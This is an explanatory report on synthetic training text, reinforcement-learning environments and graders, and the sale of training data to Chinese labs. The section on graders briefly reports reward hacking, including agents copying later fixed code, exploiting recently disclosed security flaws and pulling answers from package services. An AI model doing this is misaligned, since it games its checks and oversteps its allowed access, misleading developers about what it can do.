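### Three ways to write training text

In rewriting, the developer gives a model a real page with an instruction, such as to turn it into a table, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and then mixes the result with real pages. The page supplies the facts, so a small model can do the rewriting. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting models of 135 million to 27 billion parameters and found little benefit beyond about one billion.

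In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, variety mattered more than accuracy. When they asked for mathematical problems with solutions, Qwen 3 followed the format every time, while SmolLM2 finished only 68% of its solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text did better. The researchers attribute this to Qwen 3's repetitive output, in which 115 of 1,000 samples began with identical text.

To generate text from seed topics, a developer collects a long list of keywords or outlines, asks a model for a textbook chapter or exercise on each, and varies the intended reader so that the results differ. The facts come from what the model learned in its own training, so its errors and gaps end up in the new training text.

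In a newer variant, the model works from a source text. *It's All Training* (2026), by the company Pleias and several European universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes 100 questions about each passage, varying their type, difficulty, language and imagined asker. A second model receives a question, its passage and a related passage, and writes out the reasoning and an answer. A fifth of the questions call for a correction, a hedge or a refusal, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

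The third method adds a checker, a program that tests the model's solutions. The model writes a problem and several attempts at a solution, and the developer keeps the attempts that pass. The checker can run code or redo a calculation, for example. The SYNTH team took about 3,000 mathematical templates, changed the numbers and recomputed the answers, so the answers did not depend on a language model's arithmetic. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes another system for mathematics, which turns ordinary pretraining documents into training examples. With a checker, a developer can collect correct solutions to problems that the model solves only occasionally, and can also use the test results as the reward in reinforcement learning. Few questions in history or medicine have such a checker.

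Rewriting is the most common of these methods in pretraining. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2 (from the Chinese lab Moonshot), Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using rewriting heavily or gaining from it. Arcee AI, which is building Genesis-Science-1, trained its Trinity models on a 17-trillion-token corpus that included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them from rewritten web pages.

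### What controlled comparisons found

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters on web pages, rewritten pages, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. With a large amount of training text, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds real pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than real pages alone. Rewritten pages alone were no faster than real ones, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. The real pages were unfiltered, so ordinary filtering alone might have achieved part of the gain. Larger models seemed to benefit less.

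DatologyAI sells data curation, and its results are similarly large. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on 23.2 billion tokens of its text matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. Training was 7.7 times faster, but DatologyAI had also started from better pages. Training was 2.7 times faster than with Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's rewritten corpus.

A smaller DatologyAI experiment isolates the effect of rewriting. Models trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web pages averaged 45.5% on 14 tests. Replacing the second pass with rewritten versions of those pages raised the average to 49.2%. Models trained on a single pass through 20 billion tokens of real text averaged 46.2%, so doubling the supply of real text helped less than rewriting did.

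Such tests may overstate the benefit of rewriting, because a page rewritten as questions and answers resembles a test. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the ensembling experiments, instead measured how well models predicted ordinary web pages, again starting with 200 million real tokens. With 32 rewritten versions of each page, a model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, and the gain had levelled off. Splitting each page into parts and inserting written explanations between them raised the figure to 1.80. For a state that is short of text, these figures are a better guide than DatologyAI's 7.7, because they measure how much text the method saves rather than how much training.

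Niklaus and colleagues compared four formats with the same amount of training. Models trained only on DCLM, a carefully filtered web corpus, scored an average of 13.77 on 12 tests.

| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half real |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

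Adding real pages helped in every format, mainly on tests of common sense and everyday language. The best share of synthetic text was between 60% and 80%, at least twice the 30% that Kang and colleagues recommend. The difference may arise because Kang's team judged mixtures by loss on real text, while Niklaus's team used test scores.

The choice of test matters even more for SYNTH. In Pleias's own comparison at equal compute, a model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice questions than models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents. In the tests Niklaus and colleagues used, a model trained on SYNTH scored 10.03, well below one trained on DCLM. SYNTH consists largely of questions with reasoned answers, so it prepares a model better for answering questions than for continuing ordinary prose.

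### Model collapse

Training on synthetic text could also make models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this danger in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. It arises when developers train one model on real text and then train each later model on the output of the one before it. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in a share p of documents and a model writes n documents, the chance that none of them mentions the fact is about e^(−np). For a fact expected to appear once in the whole output, that chance is 37%. Once the fact is gone, no later model in the chain can recover it, and the text grows more uniform with each round.

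Kang and colleagues report that Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found harm when as little as 1% of the training text was synthetic, though Dohmatob's model had only 124 million parameters and was trained on simple stories.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse happens when synthetic text replaces the real text, and that developers can avoid it by adding synthetic text to the real text instead. Kim and colleagues objected in 2025 that this work compared models with unequal amounts of compute and data, but their own experiment supports its conclusion. They had a model of 300 million parameters write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model predicted real text better than the one that wrote the synthetic text.

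Kang and colleagues found mixed evidence of collapse. They saw no sign of it with rewritten pages, but generated textbooks raised the loss roughly as the theory predicts. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so they can't rule out slow damage over many generations of models. Still, two rival states can both keep a copy of Common Crawl to mix with synthetic text, so collapse shouldn't hurt one more than the other.

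### What rewriting cannot add

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on synthetic text:

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

W is some fact about the world, T is all the text the writing model has learned from or been given, and S is the text it writes. I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable contains about another. If the model has no other contact with the world, S can't contain more information about W than T does.

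Rewriting still helps because a model learns only part of a page's content from training on it once. Some of the gain may also come from what the rewriting model learned in its own training. In the 2026 experiments, Kim and colleagues generated the rewrites with Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on vastly more text than the small models they were training. They doubt that this explains the whole gain, since a student model five times as large gained even more from the same text. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the Llama model got better at recalling facts by training on its own rewrites. To the extent that the gain comes from the rewriting model's earlier training, the new model is partly a copy of that model.

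Models trained on SYNTH were better than comparable open models at recalling facts from its source articles, but much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. *It's All Training* attributes the weaker results to SYNTH's limited set of sources. More questions about the same articles would not have taught the models facts that the articles don't contain.

The limit matters less for things that a model can work out. Theorems in geometry follow from axioms, so a model with a proof checker can produce correct proofs that nobody has written before. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry this way, entirely on synthetic problems. Simulators can similarly generate training data for robots when the physics is well understood.

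Someone has to observe how a particular alloy aged inside a reactor, which patients in a trial had a stroke, or what a rival's submarine sounds like, because reasoning alone can't reveal these facts. If only one state holds the observations, it keeps its advantage however much text its rivals generate. Even Delphi-2M's artificial patient histories came from a model that had learned from real patients. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually need to learn from real-world observation and experiment to know more about the world than people do.

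Synthetic methods can even make a private archive more valuable to its owner. The SYNTH team turned about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion. At that ratio, the 2.7 billion tokens in a million intelligence reports would become 2.7 trillion. Most of these would repeat the same facts, but models seem to learn facts reliably by seeing them restated in many ways. Pleias used the method to build a telecommunications model, which improved significantly on tests in that field. A rival could use the same method but would still lack the owner's documents.

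### The compute cost under a cap

Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which uses about two operations per active parameter. A model with 30 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations to generate a trillion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, a hundred times as many. The table compares other cases with that training run.

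| Synthetic text | Operations | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10^22 | 1% |
| The same, when the model also reads a source page as long as each rewrite | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2% |
| 5 trillion tokens from a 100-billion-parameter model | 10^24 | 17% |
| 1 trillion tokens from the 30-billion-parameter model, when it writes 100 tokens for each one kept | 6 × 10^24 | 100% |

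The last case could plausibly arise if a model writes ten tokens, most of them reasoning, for each token of its final answer, and only one answer in ten passes the checker. If the developer also trains on the reasoning in the accepted answers, the compute used per token kept falls by a factor of ten. Synthetic text therefore takes little compute when a small model rewrites pages, and a lot when a large model solves hard problems.

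*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* gives a simple rule for when the expense is worthwhile. If better text has a compute multiplier of m, a developer breaks even by spending this share of the original budget on it:

1 − 1/m

The 17% case yields a net gain in compute only if m is above 1.2. The 100% case can't yield one in a single training run, however good the text is. The article concludes from published multipliers of 6 to 9 that developers should spend about 80% of their compute on data. This seems too high because it is close to the break-even point. With a multiplier of 6, the remaining 20% of the budget would be equivalent to 120% of the full budget, so most of the benefit would be lost. Some of those multipliers also come from filtering, which uses much less compute than generating text.

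The computing time needed to generate synthetic text varies widely. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about 14,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An earlier dataset, REWIRE, took about 352,000 chip-hours for 400 billion tokens because its makers used a 70-billion-parameter model, and it gave worse results on the same tests. Arcee AI needed more than a million chip-hours for Trinity's synthetic text.

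Synthetic text would take up a larger share of a treaty's limit if the treaty counted chips rather than operations. By the two-operations rule, Niklaus and colleagues used about 1.7 × 10^21 operations to write their text, but their chips could have performed about 5 × 10^22 in the same time. Even including the operations needed to read the source pages, they probably used only about a tenth of the chips' capacity, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when a model writes one token after another. Large training runs commonly use a third or more of capacity.

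A state doesn't have to spend compute generating synthetic text that others have already published. Pleias and Niklaus et al. have released their corpora, so any developer can download more than 500 billion synthetic tokens and use its whole compute allowance for training. A state that generates its own text spends that compute once and can reuse the text for every later model.

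## Reinforcement-learning environments as a substitute for collected data

Reinforcement learning (RL) requires good tasks and a way to grade attempts at them, rather than a large archive. Skilled developers can build these tasks in mathematics and programming without private records. Realistic office work is harder to simulate, and AI companies now pay for real businesses' messages and files to help them simulate it. RL therefore makes these business records more valuable, while making some other private collections less important.

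### Eight attempts at one task

A reinforcement-learning (RL) environment is the software a model works in during training, such as a folder of program code, a spreadsheet or a copy of a travel website. Each task has an instruction and a grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for Epoch AI, give the example of a program with a bug. The model edits the code, and the grader reruns the tests that failed before to check whether they now pass.

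The model attempts the same task several times, with different results because it picks its tokens partly at random. In the method used by DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the update after each attempt depends on how its score compares with the others:

A_i = R_i − mean(R)

R_i is the score of attempt i, mean(R) is the average score of all attempts at that task, and A_i sets the direction and strength of the update. A positive A_i makes the tokens of that attempt more probable, and a negative A_i makes them less probable.

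Suppose a model tries to fix the bug eight times and succeeds twice. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25, and A_i is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and every A_i is 0. The model then learns nothing from the task, although the attempts have used compute.

If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success and one failure in eight attempts is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

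| Success rate per attempt | Chance that eight attempts teach something |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 70% | 94% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 100% | 0% |

Several practitioners told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% rate, 64 attempts include a success about 73% of the time, but they take eight times as much compute as eight attempts. The right tasks also change during training, because as the model improves, it starts to solve tasks it always failed before, and others become too easy. One practitioner suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty. Without that supply, a state at its compute limit would waste much of its RL budget.

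### From DeepSeek-R1 to tasks that models write

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way on mathematics and programming, but OpenAI published little about the method. The public starting point is DeepSeek-R1, released with a detailed paper in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without any worked examples. The grader compared final answers with known solutions or ran the model's code against tests. R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that the compute for R1's post-training cost $294,000, excluding the much larger cost of the pretrained model.

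DeepSeek-R1 relied on existing questions with known answers. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek's models were writing many of the tasks and building some of the environments. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 85,000 tasks of four kinds.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | Models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real code from GitHub | Existing bug reports |
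| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real programming tool | Existing problems |
| General office and everyday tasks | 4,417 | Made by models | Models |

For the general tasks, a model received a category, such as planning a trip, and collected data on hotels, restaurants and sights from the internet. It wrote small programs to look up this data, then an easy task, a solution and a program to check the solution. It then made the task harder step by step. In one example, the traveller wants three days without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, and the budget for meals depends on the price of the hotel. Finding a plan that fits takes a long search, but a short program can check one, so a model can write tasks that it mostly can't solve. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded on 12% of first attempts and GPT-5 on 62%.

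DeepSeek kept only the general tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. None of the instructions for the search, coding and general tasks came from real users' conversations. That is good evidence that a developer can make useful RL tasks without an archive of private records.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which a single model both invents tasks and solves them. The model has to work out a short program's output from its input, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. The system checks answers by running the code. The model earns no reward for proposing a task that it always or never solves, because identical results on every attempt teach it nothing. In mathematics and programming, the system did better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of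 problems chosen by people. However, "zero data" describes only this stage of training, since the model had already been pretrained on a vast amount of text and code.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes the most automated version of this approach so far. DeepSeek did not change its post-training algorithms and put nearly all its effort into tasks and environments, which it credits with "essentially all of the observed gains". It also used RL to train the model to write better tasks, with rewards for difficulty and correctness. For programming, one model designs a task, another builds the environment, several others attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. If the inspector finds a fault, another model repairs the task and sends it back for checking. Training required millions of environments running at once, so this method takes a lot of ordinary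 computing as well as AI chips.

Other developers have published their methods, and some have published the environments too. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents an open system that has generated 1,000 environments for activities such as shopping, finance and travel, partly because DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had not released theirs. *Agent-World* (2026) starts from public descriptions of real software tools and fills its environments with data from the web. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many similar projects, including one that draws on 30,000 software interfaces from existing datasets.

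Programming has the best supply of tasks because GitHub holds millions of records of a problem, its solution and the tests for it, but few of these records are usable. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 tasks, less than 5%. Another project gets more tasks from the same code by inserting bugs into working programs. A state with no private archive could use both methods.

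### What a task costs

Developers also buy tasks from specialist companies. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of these companies in January 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. The environment can cost extra. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the workplace messaging service Slack. Developers can reuse an environment for later models, and a single copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks.

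The compute used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, a start-up that builds software environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during RL. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending a billion dollars on environments over a year, which would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. By Mechanize's estimate, training on them would take another $1.2 billion of compute. A compute cap therefore limits how many tasks a state can use, and owning more helps little unless the extra tasks are better. A bad task also wastes the compute spent on it, so paying $1,000 less for a worse task may not save money overall.

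Two founders of environment companies independently said exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. An exclusive contract keeps a rival from using those tasks, but the rival can pay other experts to write similar ones. Many vendors will sell to several customers, and Kourabi and Patel think at least one large American vendor also sells to Chinese labs.

The interviewees saw quality control as the main bottleneck. One founder said the hard part was managing experts and checking their work, rather than finding them. For example, contractors may use a language model to write the tasks they are paid to write themselves. Hastily made copies of websites often have too many bugs to be useful for training.

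Graders are another common source of trouble, because a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. In a software task, it might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. DeepSeek found its agents exploiting recently disclosed security flaws and getting answers from services that distribute software packages. Each grader needs many rounds of testing, so organisations that are good at this work have an advantage. Rivals can learn to do it, but it may take them a while.

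### Real work as raw material

Tasks outside mathematics and programming are much scarcer. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) notes that far fewer ready-made tasks and environments exist for work in browsers and other computer programs than for coding. Developers can invent an office, but the inboxes they invent tend to be too tidy. Real ones contain half-finished conversations, contradictory instructions and files with misleading names. According to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, Ali Ansari said that labs had come to want this "noise". His company, micro1, sells AI labs a mock holding company for agents to practise in.

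Real records can also show how people solved a problem. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The complaint is in a support ticket, the engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email explains the fix, and GitHub records the change to the code. A developer could rebuild the system as it was before the fix, give the model the ticket, and check whether its solution works.

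DeepSeek began to draw more on private usage records. For V3.2, it took instructions from the web or from models. For V4.1-Flash, it asked employees and outside partners to use the model in their daily work and volunteer their records. It then built imitations of the business software that appeared in those records and turned the model's failures into new tasks. Its programming tasks came from the same people's coding sessions and from public GitHub code. So even the most automated method relies partly on private logs, although a company can collect them through use of its own product, without an old archive.

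Companies with many users have more of this material. Kourabi and Patel contrast RL with pretraining, for which they say every developer had the same data. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them, though Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to slow its use of this knowledge. Google has also made it harder for outsiders to copy data from its products. Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, trained competitive models on their users' behaviour without the resources of a large lab.

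In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, the blogger seanzcai divides this kind of training data into records of actual work and "contrived" tasks that hired experts make up. The blogger argues that these tasks get worse the further the experts are from their normal jobs, especially in fields where good work is hard to recognise. In this view, contrived tasks may be enough to teach a model the basics, but later improvement needs records of actual work. The argument is plausible, but the blogger offers evaluations and advice to data companies, and the argument is based on experience rather than an experiment.

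It is also unclear how exclusive such records would be. In the *TILES* experiment with customers' business documents, a company's files helped mainly with questions about that company. But an RL developer wants to teach a general way of working, so records from another company of the same kind would probably work nearly as well. Every large economy has software firms, banks and airlines, and some go out of business every year, which could give other developers a chance to acquire similar records.

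### Buying the records of failed companies

The market for these records grew quickly in 2026. In April, SimpleClosure, an American company that helps start-ups shut down, opened Asset Hub, a marketplace where they can sell their code, documents and messages. Gizmodo, using figures from Forbes, reported nearly 100 deals in the previous year at $10,000 to $100,000 each. By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), and SimpleClosure expected to return more than $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year. One founder received about $25,000 for the code of a failed cryptocurrency company and expected around $15,000 more for its files and messages.

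Buyers also approach companies that haven't failed. In the summer of 2026, Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, offered the founder of the software start-up Warmly up to $300,000 for the company's Slack messages, code records, files and meeting transcripts. The offer came eight days after Warmly announced its sale to a larger firm, and the founder refused it. Protege, another data company, handled deals worth at least $100 million in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

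The largest known sale of this kind involved Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that closed in May 2026. Google outbid Mercor and agreed to pay $10 million for about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that the flight attendants' union sued and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal. Google then agreed to exclude medical, disciplinary and identity records, remove identifying details and let an independent assessor check the result. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale in November.

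Google paid $10 million for the messages, or less than two cents each. At the usual prices, that would have bought between 5,000 and 50,000 finished tasks, whereas Google still has to turn the messages into tasks. Google evidently expects them to be useful, but MIT Technology Review found that no company had published a test comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. The amount of data may not matter much. Nick Heiner, who runs this work at the data company Surge AI, said that one company's Slack history could be worth more than another's Slack, emails and calendars combined if its conversations were varied and detailed.

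Privacy law could make access to company data uneven between countries. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train its Grok models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, points out that a failed company in Europe can't sell data it never had the right to sell. An American developer may therefore be able to buy records at home that a European one could not. A government that can order its own companies to hand over their files might have even easier access.

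### Does RL add abilities?

How far RL can replace collected data depends partly on whether it teaches a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it got from pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL by giving them many attempts at each problem and counting how many problems they solved at least once. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

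1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). They gave the models many attempts at each problem, which can reveal solutions that a single attempt would miss. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. In one mathematics test of a 32-billion-parameter model, the original version solved about nine percentage points more of the problems with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods mostly made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Training on the outputs of a stronger model, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning.

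Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and that hundreds of attempts give it many chances to do so. When they also required the reasoning to be sound, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts. But they used another language model to assess the reasoning, so the result depends on its reliability.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia thought that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weak, and smaller on mathematics it already did well. This is fairly strong evidence that RL can add abilities, at least in small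 models trained for a long time on varied tasks.

The dispute matters less for everyday use than for a state with too little pretraining data. Someone who asks a model to repair a program wants a correct repair on the first or second attempt, so raising the success rate from 1% to 90% is a large gain whether or not the ability is new. But a model can't learn from a task it always fails, so pretraining has to make the first successes possible, although training on easier tasks can then prepare the model for harder ones. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining were still ahead after RL.

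RL is also a poor way to teach facts, because practice, like synthetic text, can't supply measurements that nobody gave the model. RL brought DeepSeek's V3.2 roughly level with GPT-5 in reasoning, but DeepSeek acknowledged that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models. DeepSeek attributed the gap to less training compute and planned to close it with more pretraining.

### Fields without a clear grader

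A state could make up for its lack of private office or laboratory data if skills learned in mathematics and programming carried over to other work, but the evidence that they do is mixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Maggie Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), found that many models trained for mathematics improved little elsewhere. But in their controlled comparison, a model trained by RL on mathematics kept or improved its other skills, while one trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of them.

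DeepSeek found that training V3.2 on model-generated general tasks alone improved its use of unfamiliar software tools on three benchmarks. This shows that skills learned from invented tasks can carry over to new environments. An earlier model that had done RL only on coding and search showed no such improvement. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that developers need a variety of tasks, not just programming.

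These benchmarks still have answers that a program can check. For a legal memo or a business plan, developers usually ask experts to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a model score the attempts against it. DeepSeek used rubrics for V3.2's general questions. The method makes RL possible in many more fields, but a model may learn to write answers that score well but that an experienced lawyer would reject. Experts can compare finished work directly, as they did in OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, but this is too slow and expensive for the many thousands of attempts in a training run.

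Old records can be used to grade a model if they include the outcome. A tax office knows which suspicious returns turned out to be fraudulent, and a drug regulator knows which trials failed. A developer could give a model only the evidence available at the time and score its predictions against what happened later. The "workbenches" that Arcee AI is building from old research projects for Genesis-Science-1 could work similarly. A few thousand closed cases might be enough, but most rival governments also have tax offices and drug trials.

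## Training data that crosses borders by sale or by copying

A data advantage lasts only while rivals can't get the data or something that works as well. In 2026, reporters found that American companies that build training data for OpenAI and Anthropic were also selling to Chinese labs. Such sales pass on tasks and graders. That year, Anthropic and then the US government accused Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model picks up some of what the stronger one learned from its tasks and graders.

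### What Chinese labs buy

Forbes reported in August 2026 that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got this figure second-hand from two entrepreneurs, who said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, in *The $500M Side Door*, adds that the executives were estimating the size of the market. The figure covers all kinds of data labelling, and Forbes gave no separate amount for reinforcement-learning environments.

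The figures for single companies are smaller. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, and AfterQuery, a younger vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, according to Roko's Basilisk, citing the Forbes story. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million (周, 2026, in *揭秘Mercor*), so 2% of a quarter's revenue would be roughly $6 million, or about $25 million a year. Together the two companies would account for about 15% of Forbes's total. Either vendors such as Surge AI and Turing, which haven't disclosed their Chinese sales, make up most of the rest, or the total is too high. In December Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but put them at less than 1% of revenue (Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*).

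Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) estimates China's core budget for high-end training data at one to two billion yuan, less than $300 million. This also suggests caution about the Forbes figure, since the two are compatible only if a good part of the $500 million goes on routine labelling. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts each leading American lab's spending on annotation at roughly $1 billion a year by 2025. Six Chinese labs sharing $500 million would average about $83 million each, a twelfth as much.

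Vendors evidently expect the trade to grow. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. In November, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, named nine companies that had done work for Chinese labs. EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied by company and doesn't show that all nine sold environments. ChinaTalk did review data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

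The vendors can pass on some of the value of an American lab's dataset without reselling it. Roko's Basilisk describes how vendors develop grading rules and checking procedures on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use the same methods to make standard packages for several buyers. A lab that buys a standard package avoids months of trial and error that somebody else paid for. An exclusive contract covers the particular tasks but can't easily cover what the vendor's staff learned while making them.

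Theft could spread the material even more cheaply. In March 2026 a hacking group claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the asking price for a non-exclusive copy was allegedly $1 million, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

### Whether the purchases made better models

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wrote in January 2026 that Surge was selling environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. The firm believed that access to these environments had "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. This is the strongest published statement that bought data helped Chinese models. But it is a judgement by well-informed outsiders, who could not compare either model with a version trained without the purchases.

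Mercor has published results from post-training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an Alibaba model, on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists, according to EconoTimes. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the usual $200 to $2,000 a task, the training set would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million, a small sum for a lab of Alibaba's size. The gain is too large to be chance. However, Mercor sells such tasks, and a model trained on one company's tasks will probably do better on that company's tests than on others. Mercor also doesn't appear to have trained a second copy on model-written tasks, which would show what the experts added.

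DeepSeek's results suggest that a lab can manage without buying training data. DeepSeek credits nearly all the recent gains of V4.1-Flash to tasks and environments, many of which its own models built. bayesiansapien (2026), summarising a trip report by the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert, also says that Chinese labs prefer to build RL data and environments rather than buy them. Buying data may therefore do more to save a lab time than to give it abilities it couldn't otherwise get.

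### Proposals to stop the sales

Ibrahim Dagher, a law and philosophy student at Yale, makes the fullest case for restrictions in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare. He starts by noting that the United States closely controls chip sales to China but has hardly any law covering training data. By one industry count, four American companies have more than 75% of the training data market. They built their skill over years of repeated orders, in which a lab finds out what its model still can't do and asks the vendor for more tasks of that kind. Dagher concludes that China couldn't quickly replace these companies.

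Dagher also argues that training data takes a lot of compute to make. Vendors use frontier models to write material and judge attempts, and Mercor's chief executive has said the company spends more on tokens than on its employees. A Chinese lab making the same data itself would have to use its own scarce chips. This may be the most important part of the argument for two states with equal compute, because a state that buys data benefits from computation done on someone else's machines.

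The legal route uses powers that the president already has. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares a national emergency can regulate dealings with foreign countries. President Biden used it in 2024 to restrict sales of Americans' personal data, such as genomes and location records, to China and other "countries of concern". The Justice Department's rules under that order exclude data that doesn't relate to an individual, so they leave out most of what Mercor or Surge sells. Dagher wants a new order and a new rule that would:

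- bar vendors from selling directly to Chinese AI developers on a government list;
- make vendors find out who owns any other customer and what the data will train;
- exempt open datasets and environments that anyone can get.

The exemption has a legal purpose. The same act protects trade in "informational materials", and the First Amendment protects speech, so Dagher would regulate made-to-order data as a service. Vendors would probably challenge that distinction, since a lawyer's written explanation of a contract is information no matter who ordered it. Enforcement looks easier than for many exports because the vendors have only a few well-known customers, and people who report violations receive 10% to 30% of the penalties under existing law.

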